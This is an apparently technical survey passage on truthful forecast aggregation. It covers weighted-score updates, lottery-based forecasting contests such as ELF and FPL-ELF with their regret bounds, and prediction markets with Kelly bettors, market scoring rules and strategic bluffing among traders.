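A patient buyer can take almost all of the seller's revenue, while a patient forecaster under WSU gains a few millionths of the weight. Much of this difference arises because the seller learns the buyer's value only from the buyer's replies, and no later event exposes a false reply. An aggregator scores each report against an outcome that the component doesn't control, so shading a forecast raises the component's expected loss in that round, according to its own belief. Shading benefits the component only if the change in its later stakes makes up for that increase.

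Discounting helps here too, but by changing the relative value of early and late selections. For a component that discounts heavily, the next round matters most, and WSU is truthful for that round. Delay is less useful here than against a buyer, because Haghtalab and colleagues' argument depends on the agent having something to lose today, and a component that values only its future weight does not. If the aggregator ignored every result for 70 rounds, it would postpone the rewards for honesty and shading equally, so their relative value would stay the same. Delay would work better if the aggregator also paid each component a proper score every round, because shading would then cost the component money immediately.

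Batching updates helps for a different reason. In the two-round example, if the aggregator waits until both outcomes are in and applies both results to the opening shares of 0.5, the first result no longer affects the stakes in the second round. Honest reporting then gives an expected final share of 0.5 + 0.1125η, without the η³ term, and any misreport lowers that share. The incentive to misreport returns for a component that plans beyond the end of the batch. The aggregator also has to use out-of-date weights until the batch ends.

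A lower learning rate η also reduces the effect of each result on later stakes. In the two-round example, the best misreport shrinks with the square of η, and the gain from it shrinks with the fifth power of η. *Efficient Competitions* relies on a similar effect for its guarantee of approximate truthfulness, which holds for every α that the formula allows.

All of these results for forecasters hold the rivals' later reports fixed. Freeman and colleagues compare a component's honest and dishonest plans against the same sequence of rival reports. *Efficient Competitions* does the same, but conjectures that its guarantee would still hold if rivals could respond to what they had seen. The strategic arms show why the assumption matters, since their arrangement depends on each arm's payment in one round changing what the other pays in later rounds. Forecasters who bear the cost of their own research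 might reach a similar arrangement, in which they all do little research and share the selections. No proper scoring rule prevents this, because each forecaster could honestly report a poorly informed belief. Where components revise their forecasts after seeing each other's, as traders in a prediction market do, one may gain by bluffing first and correcting its forecast later.

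## Choosing one winner: exaggeration, lotteries and truthful selection over time

Forecasting contests often reward only the top of the ranking. Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions, ranks entries by how well they predict data that the entrants haven't seen, and gives prizes to the highest-ranked. An aggregator does much the same if it always follows the component with the best score so far. Even if the score is proper, each component is then rewarded only for scoring better than its rivals.

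### How a single prize rewards misreporting

Suppose one event decides the contest and the loss is quadratic. A component believes the chance of rain is 0.60 and knows that its only rival will report 0.70. If it reports 0.60, it has the lower loss only if the day stays dry, so it wins with probability 0.4. If it reports 0.71, it has the lower loss whenever it rains, so it wins with probability 0.6. Because only the ranking determines the winner, the component benefits from misreporting even though its expected loss rises from 0.240 to 0.252.

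An honest forecaster may even have no chance of winning. In an example from *Efficient Competitions*, three forecasters report 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 for an event with a true probability of 0.5. The forecaster at 0.9 wins if the event happens, and the one at 0.1 wins if it doesn't. The most accurate forecaster can win only by reporting a probability more extreme than one of its rivals', which raises its chance of winning from 0 to 0.5.

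The best misreport can be a small change from the honest forecast rather than a move close to certainty. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) describes a contest to estimate a quantity that is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If three forecasters all report the mean, 0.5, each wins a third of the time. A forecaster that moves to just below 0.5 wins almost half the time, because it no longer shares the lower half of the range with the others. If it moved to 0, it would win only a quarter of the time.

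At least one contest winner has described using such a strategy. Kaggle's annual March Mania contest asks entrants for the probability of each result in an American college basketball tournament. Andrew Landgraf, who won in 2017, told Kaggle that he had modelled both the games and his competitors' likely entries, then searched for "the submission with the highest chance of finishing with a prize" (a place in the top five). He didn't say in that account how far he moved from his own estimates or in which direction, and one winner is weak evidence of how many other entrants do the same.

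Misreporting does not always make a combined forecast worse. Witkowski and colleagues cite a 2013 model by Lichtendahl and colleagues in which forecasters have both shared public information and private information. In that model, a simple average of strategic forecasts is more accurate than one of honest forecasts. A likely reason is that averaging honest forecasts gives too much weight to the public information, and exaggeration offsets this. Witkowski and colleagues respond that more advanced aggregation methods consistently beat simple averages in practice and can make use of honest reports.

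Choosing a different score doesn't remove the incentive. Witkowski and colleagues prove that no deterministic contest can make honesty strictly the best policy. With one event, such as rain, and fixed rival reports, a report can win in both outcomes, only if it rains, only if it stays dry, or never. A forecaster can choose from infinitely many probabilities, so many different reports must win in the same cases. A forecaster whose belief matches one of these reports loses nothing by submitting another. Adding events creates more possible sets of winning outcomes, but still finitely many. A contest that gives every belief its own best report therefore has to involve chance.

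### A lottery for each event

Witkowski and colleagues' solution, which they first published in 2018, is a lottery that gives accurate forecasters better odds. With K components and one event, component i wins with probability

(1/K)(1 − ℓᵢ + ℓ̄₋ᵢ),

where ℓᵢ is its loss and ℓ̄₋ᵢ is the average loss of the others. Every component starts with a chance of 1/K, which rises if it does better than the others and falls if it does worse. The chances always add up to 1. The formula turns Kilgour and Gerchak's competitive scoring rule into odds.

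In the example with a belief of 0.60 and a rival at 0.70, the lottery makes honesty the better choice.

| Report | Chance of winning if rain | Chance if dry | Expected chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 (honest) | 0.465 | 0.565 | 0.505 |
| 0.71 | 0.503 | 0.493 | 0.499 |

The component's own loss has a fixed coefficient of −1/K, so with a proper loss the honest report gives the best chance of winning. A component's attitude to risk doesn't change this, because it can only win or not win, so a higher chance of winning is always better.

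Unlike some wagering mechanisms, such as the adaptive score, the lottery also remains truthful when a component thinks its rivals know something it doesn't. Witkowski and colleagues analyse a version of the adaptive score in which the scale for a component's score grows with the others' estimates of the chance of rain. A component that believes the chance of rain is 0.8 expects those estimates to be higher on days when it does rain. It therefore expects its score to count for more on those days, and its best report is 0.843. In the lottery, rivals' reports affect a component's odds of winning but not how much its own loss counts.

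However, the lottery often picks the wrong winner. With K components, none can have more than a 2/K chance of winning. Among 100 components, a perfect forecaster would win only 2% of the time, even if the other 99 were always certain and always wrong. For two components and one event, Witkowski and colleagues prove that no truthful contest can do better than the lottery, provided that the contest treats components alike, responds smoothly to their reports and always favours the more accurate one.

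With more events, the organiser can do better by holding a separate lottery for each event. The winner of each lottery gets one point, and the component with the most points wins the prize. (Witkowski and colleagues call the single lottery ELF and the version with points I-ELF, while *Efficient Competitions* uses ELF for the version with points.) If the events are independent, the chance that the most accurate component wins approaches 1 as the number of events grows. No contest could achieve this for every kind of event. If all the events were copies of the first, for example, the later ones would add no information.

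### Why honesty stays best over many events

The component with the most points wins this contest, so a point is worth more when the contest is close. Under multiplicative weights, the value of weight varied in a similar way, which gave components a reason to misreport. The lottery avoids this problem if the value of today's point doesn't depend on today's outcome.

Let V be the component's chance of winning the contest if it gets today's point, and let V′ be its average chance if one of its rivals gets the point instead. When the component lowers its loss by a small amount x, its chance of getting the point rises by x/K, and each rival's chance falls by an equal part of that amount. Its chance of winning the contest is therefore

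A − (ℓᵢ/K)(V − V′),

where A doesn't depend on its report. As long as V − V′ is positive and is the same whether it rains or not, the component does best by minimising its expected loss, which means reporting its belief.

V − V′ is positive if today's point might decide the contest. To guarantee this, Witkowski and colleagues adjust the scores so that no component is ever certain to get a point. The organiser should also wait until all the forecasts are in before drawing the lotteries. Otherwise, a component that had fallen too far behind to win would have no incentive to make its remaining reports truthful.

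For V − V′ to be the same in both outcomes, the component must not expect today's result to reveal anything about later events. Witkowski and colleagues call this condition belief independence. A component's beliefs about one event, including its beliefs about what its rivals will report, must be independent of its beliefs about every other event. It may still think its rivals are more accurate than it is, or that they are better at some events than others.

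Without belief independence, the incentive to misreport can be very large. Suppose two components compete over 101 days, and one of them believes the chance of rain on the first day is 0.6. It also believes that if it rains that day, its rival's model works perfectly and will make no errors on the other 100 days. If the first day is dry, the rival will report 0.5 on every later day. The component itself will report 0.5 on those days either way.

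The first point decides the contest only if the two components split the other 100 points evenly. The chance of an even split is about 8% after a dry first day and 0.3% after a rainy one, when the component would almost certainly lose anyway. The point is therefore about 25 times as valuable if the day is dry, so the component's best first report is about 0.06 instead of 0.6.

Belief independence is hard to satisfy with daily forecasts. A wet day often makes another wet day more likely, and a component usually learns how good its rivals are as the series goes on. The organiser could avoid the assumption by picking one event at random and using only the lottery for that event, but then no component could have more than a 2/K chance of winning.

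### How many events the lottery needs

*Efficient Competitions* measures a forecaster's inaccuracy by the average squared difference between its beliefs and the true probabilities. A contest succeeds if the winner's inaccuracy is within ε of the best forecaster's, and the organiser wants the chance of failure to be at most δ. For the lottery with points, Witkowski and colleagues' analysis required

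2(K − 1)²/ε² · ln(4(K − 1)/δ)

events. *Efficient Competitions* reduces this to

5(K − 1)/ε² · ln(4(K − 1)/δ).

The lottery is unchanged. The improvement comes from estimating more precisely how much luck affects the totals. A component's chance of winning a point is at most 2/K per event, so with many components its total varies much less than the earlier proof allowed for.

The table compares these bounds for ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. The last column uses the 442 forecasters in March Mania 2017. The regularised rule, from *Efficient Competitions*, is only approximately truthful.

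| Method | 10 components | 100 components | 442 components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery, earlier bound | 107,000 | 17.6 million | 407 million |
| Lottery, improved bound | 30,000 | 444,000 | 2.3 million |
| Regularised rule | 120,000 | 166,000 | 196,000 |
| Best score wins, if all reports are honest | 1,060 | 1,520 | 1,820 |

March Mania 2017 asked for forecasts of 2,278 possible pairings, but a knockout tournament with 68 teams has only 67 games, so only 67 of those forecasts could be tested against results.

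These numbers of events guarantee success, but a contest might need far fewer. Still, the number the lottery needs does grow with K. Suppose one component is perfect and all the others are always certain and always wrong. The perfect component gets each point with probability 2/K, and each of the others gets it with probability just under 1/K. With many poor components, one of them is likely to finish ahead by luck unless there are more than about (K/4) ln K events. *Efficient Competitions* extends this result to all truthful contests that treat components alike, award one point per event and choose the component with the most points.

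### What approximate truthfulness means

The regularised rule needs fewer events when there are many components because it uses every component's score directly. After the last event, it selects component i with probability proportional to

exp(η · total scoreᵢ),

where the score for each event is 1 minus the quadratic loss. This is Hedge applied once to the whole set of events. It belongs to a family of methods called follow the regularised leader, which favour the component with the best total but avoid putting too much probability on it too quickly. A tiny change in one report therefore can't suddenly change the winner, as it can when the best score always wins.

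Under the regularised rule, a component's best report may differ from its belief, but only slightly. *Efficient Competitions* calls a rule γ-approximately truthful if any plan containing a report more than γ away from the component's belief is strictly dominated, meaning that some other plan gives the component a better chance of winning whatever its rivals report. The regularised rule meets this definition with γ = 4η when η is below 1/4.

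A more common definition, which is much easier to satisfy, limits how much a component can gain by misreporting. An organiser could pick the winner at random 99% of the time and otherwise give the prize to the component with the best score. No misreport could then raise a component's chance of winning by more than one percentage point, but components would exaggerate as much as before. An aggregator needs reports that are close to beliefs, so it needs the stricter definition.

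The proof considers one event at a time. As with normalised weights, a component's best report is its true odds multiplied by a ratio, which compares how much extra score is worth in the two outcomes. Under the regularised rule, this ratio is at most exp(3η), whatever happens in the other events. The table's figures use η = 0.0025, which limits the ratio to about 1.0075 and keeps every undominated report within 0.01 of the belief. Halving η would halve that margin but double the number of events in the bound.

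Unlike the lottery's guarantee, this one assumes that a component treats its rivals' reports as fixed and learns nothing about the outcome from them. It also leaves a small reward for predicting what rivals will report. *Efficient Competitions* leaves open whether an exactly truthful contest could succeed with as few events.

### Selecting a component in every round

An aggregator usually has to select a component every day, not just once at the end. Freeman and colleagues adapt the contest by rerunning it each day on all the events so far. On day 101, for example, the aggregator holds lotteries for the events of the first 100 days and follows the component with the most points.

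This works for components that plan ahead, because each later selection comes from a contest that includes the current event. Under belief independence, reporting truthfully gives a component its best chance of winning each of these contests, so it is the best policy whichever later selections the component values.

But the original lottery can have regret that grows in proportion to the number of days. Suppose there are two components, one that always reports 1 and one that always reports 0, and it rains every other day. Each day, one component has a loss of 0 and the other a loss of 1. With only two components, the formula gives the point to the correct one with certainty.

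After an odd number of days, the component that was right most recently is one point ahead, so the aggregator selects it for the next day, when it is wrong. After an even number of days, the two are tied and the aggregator picks one at random. Over 1,000 days, the aggregator's expected loss is 750, while either component alone would have had a loss of 500. The regret of 250 would double if the series were twice as long.

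Freeman and colleagues' version, ELF-X, replaces the average loss of the other components with the average loss of all of them:

(1/K)(1 − ℓᵢ + ℓ̄).

These odds equal the payments in the weighted-score mechanism when every component stakes 1/K. In the example, the correct component now gets the point with probability 3/4. The totals become noisy, so one extra day of evidence changes the aggregator's choice only slightly. Regret over the 1,000 days falls to about 7. According to Komiyama and colleagues, the aggregator can't have vanishing regret without this change.

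Freeman and colleagues proposed ELF-X without proving a regret bound. Its regret per round diminished in their simulations, but on the football forecasts it did worse than the Weighted-Score Update (WSU). A season is short for such a random method. With five components and 267 games, a component whose loss is 0.02 below the average each game has an expected total only about one point higher than an average component's, while luck typically moves its actual total by six or seven points.

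### Penalty points and fresh lotteries

Komiyama and colleagues' rule, FPL-ELF, was the first to combine exact truthfulness for components that plan ahead with a proof of vanishing regret. It uses lotteries in which the points are penalties. Before each day's selection, the aggregator takes these steps.

1. For each past day, it picks one component at random, with equal probability.
2. It gives that component a penalty point with probability 1/2 + ℓ/4, where ℓ is the component's loss on that day.
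3. It adds up the points and selects the component with the fewest, breaking ties at random.
4. After the new outcome arrives, it discards all the points and starts again, with one more day in the record.

For example, the three rain models that reported 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3 before a rainy day have losses of 0.04, 0.16 and 0.49. Their chances of getting a penalty point for that day are 17.0%, 18.0% and 20.8%, which leaves a 44% chance that no model gets one.

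The differences are small, so the rule learns slowly. If each model's losses were the same every day, after 1,000 days FPL-ELF would select the best model about 70% of the time and the second-best about 29% of the time. Hedge, with a learning rate of 0.047, would give the best model 99.6% of the weight.

Honest reporting is a component's best strategy for much the same reason as in the original contest. Its chance of a penalty point rises linearly with its loss, and under belief independence the harm from a point doesn't depend on that day's outcome. Drawing fresh lotteries every day keeps that harm above zero. If the aggregator kept the old points, components could infer something about the totals from its selections, and one that knew it was too far behind to be selected next would have no immediate reason to report carefully.

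Penalties help keep regret low by making the leader more stable. In a version that keeps its old points, the leader could lose its place only by getting a penalty point, and the aggregator considers it for one on only 1/K of the days. If points were rewards, the leader could lose its place whenever a close rival got one, which could happen on almost any day if there were many components.

The real rule doesn't keep its old points, but on any given day it selects each component with the same probability as the imaginary version. If the losses don't depend on the draws, the two versions have the same expected regret. Truthfulness ensures that the losses don't depend on the draws, because components report beliefs that the model treats as fixed in advance. Komiyama and colleagues can therefore analyse the imaginary version and apply the result to the real one.

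Their proof treats the points as noisy estimates of the losses. If W is 1 when a component gets a penalty point for a particular day and 0 otherwise, then

4K·W − 2

equals the component's loss on average. Choosing the fewest points is therefore the same as choosing the lowest estimated total loss. This makes FPL-ELF a form of follow the perturbed leader, an older method that adds random noise to each component's total before choosing the best. The noise prevents the aggregator from overreacting to single days but also leads to some poor choices. Komiyama and colleagues bound both effects and get regret of order √(KT) log T, provided that T is at least K.

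A second rule, FPL-ELF-ε, adapts the method to bandit feedback. In a small random fraction ε of rounds, it explores by selecting a component at random and recording its loss. In the other rounds, it draws penalty points from the recorded losses, selects the component with the fewest points, and ignores how that component performs.

With three components and 1,000 days, the formula sets ε to about 0.144, so the aggregator learns from only about 144 days. These days must be hidden from the components, since a report on any other day has no effect on later selections. Even then, if the aggregator chooses a component on every non-exploration day, only about 5% of that component's reports will affect later selections. Honesty is still strictly best for it, but the incentive is weak.

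### The price of exact truthfulness

The next table shows what each rule guarantees for components that may care about any later round.

| Rule | Feedback | Truthfulness | Worst-case regret, order of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedge with a low learning rate | Full | Reports within 4η of beliefs | √(T ln K) |
| ELF-X | Full | Exact | No proved bound |
| FPL-ELF | Full | Exact | √(KT) log T |
| FPL-ELF-ε | Bandit | Exact | T^(2/3) K^(1/3) log T |

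The exact truthfulness results in the table depend on belief independence. Hedge's bound measures regret against the components' beliefs, even though components may shade their reports slightly. Shading by at most 4η can change the quadratic loss by at most 8η per round, and *Efficient Competitions* adds this to Hedge's usual regret. Total regret is then at most 2√(10T ln K). With three components and 1,000 days, this bound is about 210, and every report is within 0.042 of the belief. The regret bound is about three times WSU's, which applies only if components optimize no further ahead than the next round.

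The main difference between Hedge and FPL-ELF is the effect of adding components. Going from three components to 300 multiplies √K by 10 but √(ln K) by only about 2.3. FPL-ELF pays this price because it uses only one component's loss from each past day, even though it has seen them all. (Komiyama and colleagues think that the additional factor of log T comes from their method of proof and not from the rule itself.)

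Holding a separate penalty lottery for every component on every past day would remove the factor of √K if everyone were honest. But Komiyama and colleagues prove that the resulting rule isn't truthful, even with two components and two days.

To see why, suppose a component cares only about being selected after two days. It believes the chance of rain on the first day is 0.5, and its rival reports 0. On the second day, the component will report 0.5 and expects its rival to be perfect. Because it expects to do worse on the second day, it needs to get ahead on the first by avoiding a penalty point when its rival gets one. The rival is more likely to get one if it rains, so a low loss helps the component more in that case. Its best first report is therefore about 0.505. FPL-ELF avoids this incentive because at most one component can get a point each day.

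This failure rules out only one possible improvement. In February 2025, Komiyama and colleagues conjectured, without proof, that every exactly truthful rule for components that plan ahead has regret of at least order √(KT). The lower bound in *Efficient Competitions* gives the conjecture some support, since it shows that truthful contests with one point per event need many more events as K grows. But the bound applies only to that kind of contest, so a truthful rule with a different design might do better.

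The extra regret that truthfulness requires under bandit feedback is also uncertain. Komiyama and colleagues believe that no exactly truthful rule can improve on T^(2/3) regret for components that plan ahead, but they haven't proved this either. For myopic components, Zimmert and Marinov's TS-Prod achieves the best possible rate, √(KT), so any unavoidable extra regret must come from planning ahead.

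An aggregator can avoid the slower rate by paying for one more forecast per round. It follows the component with the fewest penalty points and also asks a randomly chosen component for a report, which it uses only for learning. This brings regret back to order √(KT) log T but doubles the aggregator's costs if it pays a fixed fee per report. To keep the rule truthful, the aggregator must still redraw all the penalty points every round, but it need not change which component it considered for each past round.

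## Markets in which components bet against each other

In a prediction market, traders buy and sell contracts that pay 1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. A contract on rain that costs 0.65 is a fair bet for someone who puts the chance of rain at 0.65, so the price can serve as a combined forecast. Traders with more money can bet more and move the price further, and they gain or lose money according to how well they forecast. Wealth therefore serves the same purpose as the weights in an aggregator, without anyone having to assign them.

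### Wealth as weight

The price depends on how much each trader bets. Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012), in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, assume that every trader follows the Kelly rule, which maximises the long-run growth rate of wealth. A trader using this rule chooses each bet to maximise the expected logarithm of its wealth afterwards. If it believes the chance of rain is p and the price m is lower, it spends a fraction

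(p − m)/(1 − m)

of its wealth on contracts. If p is below m, it bets (m − p)/m of its wealth on a dry day instead.

The market settles at the price where the two sides balance. If πᵢ is trader i's share of the total wealth, that price is

m = Σᵢ πᵢpᵢ,

the wealth-weighted average of the beliefs. After the outcome, each share becomes πᵢpᵢ/m if it rained and πᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/(1 − m) if it stayed dry. This is the Bayesian update that Bayarri and DeGroot applied to experts' weights, except that it now results from trading.

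Suppose two traders each hold half the wealth, and the first believes the probability of rain is 0.8 while the second believes it is 0.5. The price is 0.65, and the first trader bets 43% of its wealth on rain. Its share of the total wealth rises to 0.615 if it rains and falls to 0.286 if it doesn't.

Beygelzimer and colleagues measure accuracy by the logarithmic loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that a forecast gave to the actual outcome. Over any series of events, a trader's final share is its starting share multiplied by exp(L − Lᵢ), where L is the market's total loss and Lᵢ is the trader's own. No share can exceed 1, so

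L ≤ Lᵢ + ln(1/πᵢ),

with πᵢ as the starting share. If three traders start with equal wealth, the market's total loss is at most 1.10 above that of the best trader, however long the series.

In a simulation, 100 Kelly traders with fixed random beliefs bet on an event with a true probability of 0.5. The market as a whole still learned, because betting moved money to the traders whose beliefs best fit the outcomes, and the price closely followed the frequency of the event so far. After 15 rounds, in 10 of which the event had happened, wealth was most concentrated among traders with beliefs near two thirds.

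Beygelzimer and colleagues conclude that well-run markets have no "price of anarchy", the economists' term for the loss from everyone pursuing their own interests. The conclusion depends on their assumption that traders are price takers, who each ignore the effect of their own bets on the price.

### How a large trader gains by shading

A trader with half the wealth has good reason to consider its effect on the price. Say that a trader reports p if it bets as a Kelly trader with belief p would. If its true belief is b, the expected growth in the logarithm of its wealth is

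b ln(p/m) + (1 − b) ln((1 − p)/(1 − m)).

A price taker treats m as fixed and does best by reporting b. But the price is actually m = πp + (1 − π)q, where π is the trader's share and q is the average belief of everyone else, so a higher report makes its own contracts dearer. Taking this into account, the best report satisfies

p/(1 − p) · m/(1 − m) = b/(1 − b) · q/(1 − q).

The next table applies this to a trader that believes 0.8 while the rest of the market is at 0.5.

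| Share of wealth | Best report | Price if honest | Price if shaded | Growth if honest | Growth if shaded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.719 | 0.650 | 0.610 | 0.0542 | 0.0664 |
| 10% | 0.781 | 0.530 | 0.528 | 0.1585 | 0.1595 |
| 1% | 0.798 | 0.503 | 0.503 | 0.1892 | 0.1892 |

When the trader holds half the wealth, shading its report raises its expected growth in that round by more than a fifth. The trader spends 28% of its wealth instead of 43%, but gets a better price. As its share of the wealth shrinks, m approaches q, the two cancel in the formula, and the best report approaches the belief. At a 1% share, the gain in expected growth is about 0.00001.

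Traders have the same reason to shade as components with normalised weights, because the price is also the total by which the update divides. Bayarri and DeGroot's logarithmic utility would remove this incentive, but it measures a trader's wealth relative to everyone else's, whereas a Kelly trader maximises the logarithm of its own wealth. The two goals are almost the same for a small trader, because the others' combined share of wealth is always close to 1, but they differ for a large one.

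Even if a market starts with many small traders, the accurate ones become rich, so the incentive to shade is likely to grow for the traders whose beliefs are most useful to the forecast. In the example, if 0.8 is the right probability, shading by the richer trader moves the price further from it, from 0.65 to 0.61.

Such misreporting would also be hard to detect. Many bettors stake only a fraction λ of the Kelly amount, for safety. Beygelzimer and colleagues show that such a trader behaves exactly like a full Kelly trader with the belief λp + (1 − λ)m, where p is its own belief and m is the market price. In the example, a report of 0.719 looks the same as the bet of a trader that believes 0.8 and stakes 58% of the Kelly amount. Nobody could tell from the trades alone whether the trader was exploiting its size, avoiding risk or deferring to the market.

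### Hanson's market scoring rule

In the market above, every contract trades at a single price. The economist Robin Hanson proposed a different arrangement, the market scoring rule, in which traders deal with an automated market maker. The market maker posts a starting probability, and anyone may change it. A trader that moves it from r to p receives the score of p minus the score of r once the outcome is known. With the logarithmic score, the payment is

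ln(p/r) if it rains, and ln((1 − p)/(1 − r)) if it doesn't,

multiplied by a constant that sets the size of the stakes.

A trader that believes the chance of rain is 0.7 and finds the price at 0.5 expects to gain 0.082 by moving the price to 0.7, since it gains 0.336 if it rains and loses 0.511 if it doesn't. Moving the price only to 0.65 has an expected gain of 0.077. The trader's gain is the score of its new price minus the score of the earlier price, which it can't change. Because the scoring rule is proper, a trader that acts once does best by reporting its belief.

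A trader can make the same trade by buying contracts until the price reaches 0.7. The price rises gradually as the trader buys, and the trader pays the current price for each small purchase. Buying more doesn't raise what it paid for earlier contracts, so it has no reason to stop before the price reaches its belief.

*A New Understanding of Prediction Markets Via No-Regret Learning* (2010) notes that the market maker has to cover only the last trader's score, because each trader in effect pays the previous trader's score. For an event with a starting probability of 0.5, the market maker can lose at most 0.69 times the stake constant, no matter how many people trade. This subsidy is useful because without one, a rational trader would treat any offer to bet as a sign that the other side knew something, and according to the no-trade theorems of economics, risk-neutral traders with the same prior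 beliefs wouldn't trade.

The market maker keeps no record of which traders have been right. The forecast is the last report, so its quality depends on whether each trader combines its own information with what earlier trades have revealed.

### Bluffing and waiting

Traders who can return to the market may have a reason to mislead each other. Dimitrov and Sami (2008), in *Non-myopic strategies in prediction markets*, describe how a trader might trade dishonestly first and then profit by correcting the errors that others make as a result. Chen, Dimitrov and colleagues (2010), in *Gaming Prediction Markets*, analyse this strategy with a two-coin example.

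Suppose a contract pays 1 if two fair coins both land heads. Trader A sees one coin and trader B sees the other. A trades first, then B, then A again. The market starts at 0.25, the correct probability for someone who has seen neither coin.

If A is honest, it moves the price to 0.5 when its coin is heads and to 0 when it is tails. B then knows both coins and moves the price to 0 or 1. A's first trade has an expected profit of 0.216, and its second earns nothing.

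But if B trusts A completely, A can do much better. When A's coin is tails, A could move the price to 0.5 anyway and lose 0.405. If B has heads, B would conclude that both coins are heads and move the price to 1. A would then move it to 0 for an unlimited profit, because the logarithmic score is minus infinity when a forecast gives the actual outcome zero probability. B therefore can't safely trust A's first report completely.

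Chen and colleagues find an equilibrium for the case where A must either report its coin honestly or claim heads. In an equilibrium, neither trader gains by changing strategy alone. With fair coins, A reports honestly two thirds of the time and claims heads regardless of its coin the other third. When B has heads and sees a price of 0.5, B raises the price only to 0.75.

A can do better still by leaving the price at 0.25 and letting B go first.

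| A's first move | A's expected profit | B's expected profit |
|---|---|---|
| Always honest | 0.216 | 0.347 |
| Honest two thirds of the time | 0.288 | 0.275 |
| Waits | 0.347 | 0.216 |

A's and B's profits add up to about 0.56 in every row, because A's last trade always makes the price correct. A's first move affects only how they split this total, and waiting gives B the least to exploit.

Gao, Zhang and Chen (2013), in *What You Jointly Know Determines How You Act*, show that waiting is an equilibrium if B responds suitably to any other first move. In this example, a B with heads can respond to a first price of r by moving it to 3r/(1 + 2r). A's expected profit is then

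½ ln(16(1 − r)(1 + 2r)/9)

whichever way its coin landed. This is highest at r = 0.25, the starting price, so A gains nothing by moving it. The outcome isn't bluffing, then, but silence.

### When traders reveal what they know

Participants gain by waiting because each coin's result is worth more to someone who already knows the other. One head leaves the outcome open until a second head settles it.

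Many forecasts rely instead on overlapping information, where each party's signal is evidence about the same thing. Suppose the chance of rain is 0.5, and A and B each have an instrument that gives the right answer 80% of the time, with independent errors. A expects a profit of 0.193 if it trades on its reading at once, but only 0.126 if it lets B trade first.

Chen and colleagues call information of this second kind conditionally independent, meaning that once the outcome is fixed, you can learn nothing more about one trader's signal from another's. Their example is a batch of products made from either good or poor materials, where each buyer sees only whether one item breaks. They prove that with such signals, and any finite number of traders and rounds, the only equilibrium is for every trader to report honestly at its first opportunity. The coins are unconditionally independent, and with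 signals of that kind honest trading is not an equilibrium if any trader trades more than once.

They also measure how far two traders' signals complement each other by adding up what each would earn by going first and dividing the sum by the total profit available. If the ratio is above 1, as it is for the instruments (1.21), the signals are substitutes and traders gain by trading early. If it is below 1, as it is for the coins (0.77), the signals are complements and traders gain by waiting.

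Gao and colleagues prove that with more traders and independent signals, each trader withholds its information until everyone whose final turn comes earlier has finished. The final price still reflects all their information, because each trader does best by reporting honestly on its last turn. But the price may be uninformative for most of the market's life, which matters if someone needs the forecast before the market closes.

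Allowing each component to trade only once prevents it from bluffing and then correcting. The organiser also has to fix the order of trading, because a component that can choose when to trade may still delay. Chen and colleagues show that a trader with an independent signal would choose to go second.

Models trained on similar data often make the same mistakes, so their errors are dependent even when the outcome is known. A group of forecasting models therefore doesn't fit either class of signals very well and belongs in a third, where signals are dependent both before the outcome is known and given the outcome. Gao and colleagues found that some markets of this kind have honest equilibria, but they have no general rule for which ones.

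In a laboratory study by Jian and Sami (2010), which Gao and colleagues summarise, participants behaved as the theory predicts when they knew the order of trading in advance. Studies of attempts to manipulate other kinds of prediction market have had mixed results.

### Unlimited trading and the cost of late trades

If trading can go on indefinitely, no trader has a last turn on which honesty is sure to be best. Chen and colleagues prove that when traders' signals are independent, no equilibrium reveals all their information after a finite number of trades. Ostrovsky (2012), in *Information Aggregation in Dynamic Markets with Strategic Traders*, shows that for a broad class of contracts he calls separable, the price in every equilibrium still approaches the value implied by the traders' pooled information as trading continues. Roughly, a contract is separable if traders can't all agree with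 a price that their pooled information would contradict.

The contract on two heads qualifies, but a contract that pays if the two coins match does not. A trader who sees only one of the two fair coins still thinks the chance of a match is 0.5. If the price starts at 0.5, nobody has a reason to trade, even though the traders together know whether the coins match.

*Public Projects with Preferences and Predictions* (2024) takes Ostrovsky's result to mean that when markets fail to combine information, the cause is the choice of contracts, not strategic behaviour. That is fair for the price the market eventually reaches, but less reassuring for a forecast needed at a particular time. Gao and colleagues also point out that nobody had shown that the equilibria in Ostrovsky's result exist.

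Galanis and Mikhalishchev (2024) note that a small change in the traders' private information can destroy separability, and they examine markets in which traders can acquire further signals. Galanis, Ioannou and Kotronis (2019) find that separable contracts can also fail when some traders have imprecise beliefs and dislike bets with uncertain odds. The starting price can then affect how much information the market combines, and an experiment supported this.

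To discourage delay, Chen and colleagues propose a discounted rule that shrinks gains and losses by a factor δ as trading goes on. If the factor applies after every trade in the coin example, A's second trade counts δ² times as much as its first, so A does better by trading honestly early than by waiting when δ is below about 0.79. Honesty still isn't an equilibrium, because the profit from fooling a trusting B is unlimited even after discounting.

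Chen and colleagues show that the discount does guarantee that the expected gap between the price and the fully informed forecast shrinks exponentially with the number of trades. Each trader can secure at least the profit it would make by trading honestly on its own signal. If much of the information stayed hidden for long, most of the profit would come so late that it was worth almost nothing, and the traders would earn less than they could have secured.

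Their traders receive all their information at the start. If news arrived during trading, the discount would also weaken the incentive to report it, so an organiser would have to balance encouraging honest early reports against keeping the forecast up to date.

### Markets of trained classifiers

Several researchers have built markets in which the traders are classifiers, programs that estimate which category an example belongs to. *An Introduction to Artificial Prediction Markets for Classification* (Barbu and Lay, 2011) gives each classifier a budget and a betting function, which sets the fraction of the budget to spend on each category at each possible price. For every training example, the market finds the price at which the money coming in equals the money paid out, then updates the budgets.

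In the simplest version, a classifier spends a fixed fraction η of its budget and divides it according to its estimated probabilities. The price is then the budget-weighted average of the estimates, and each budget β changes to

β ← β(1 − η) + ηβ · h/c,

where h is the probability that the classifier gave to the correct category and c is that category's price. With η = 1, this is the update for Kelly traders. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, is the special case in which all budgets stay equal.

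Under other betting functions, a classifier bets less as the price rises, or bets only on examples within its speciality. In tests on finding lymph nodes in CT scans, the market raised the detection rate of AdaBoost, an established method, from 79.6% to 81.2% at three false positives per scan.

These traders can't behave strategically, because their betting functions are fixed and training changes only how much money they have. A function may respond to the price, but it doesn't account for its effect on the price or on the other traders. The good test results therefore show that prices are a useful way to combine classifiers, but they don't show how the market would perform if its traders chose their bets to increase their budgets.

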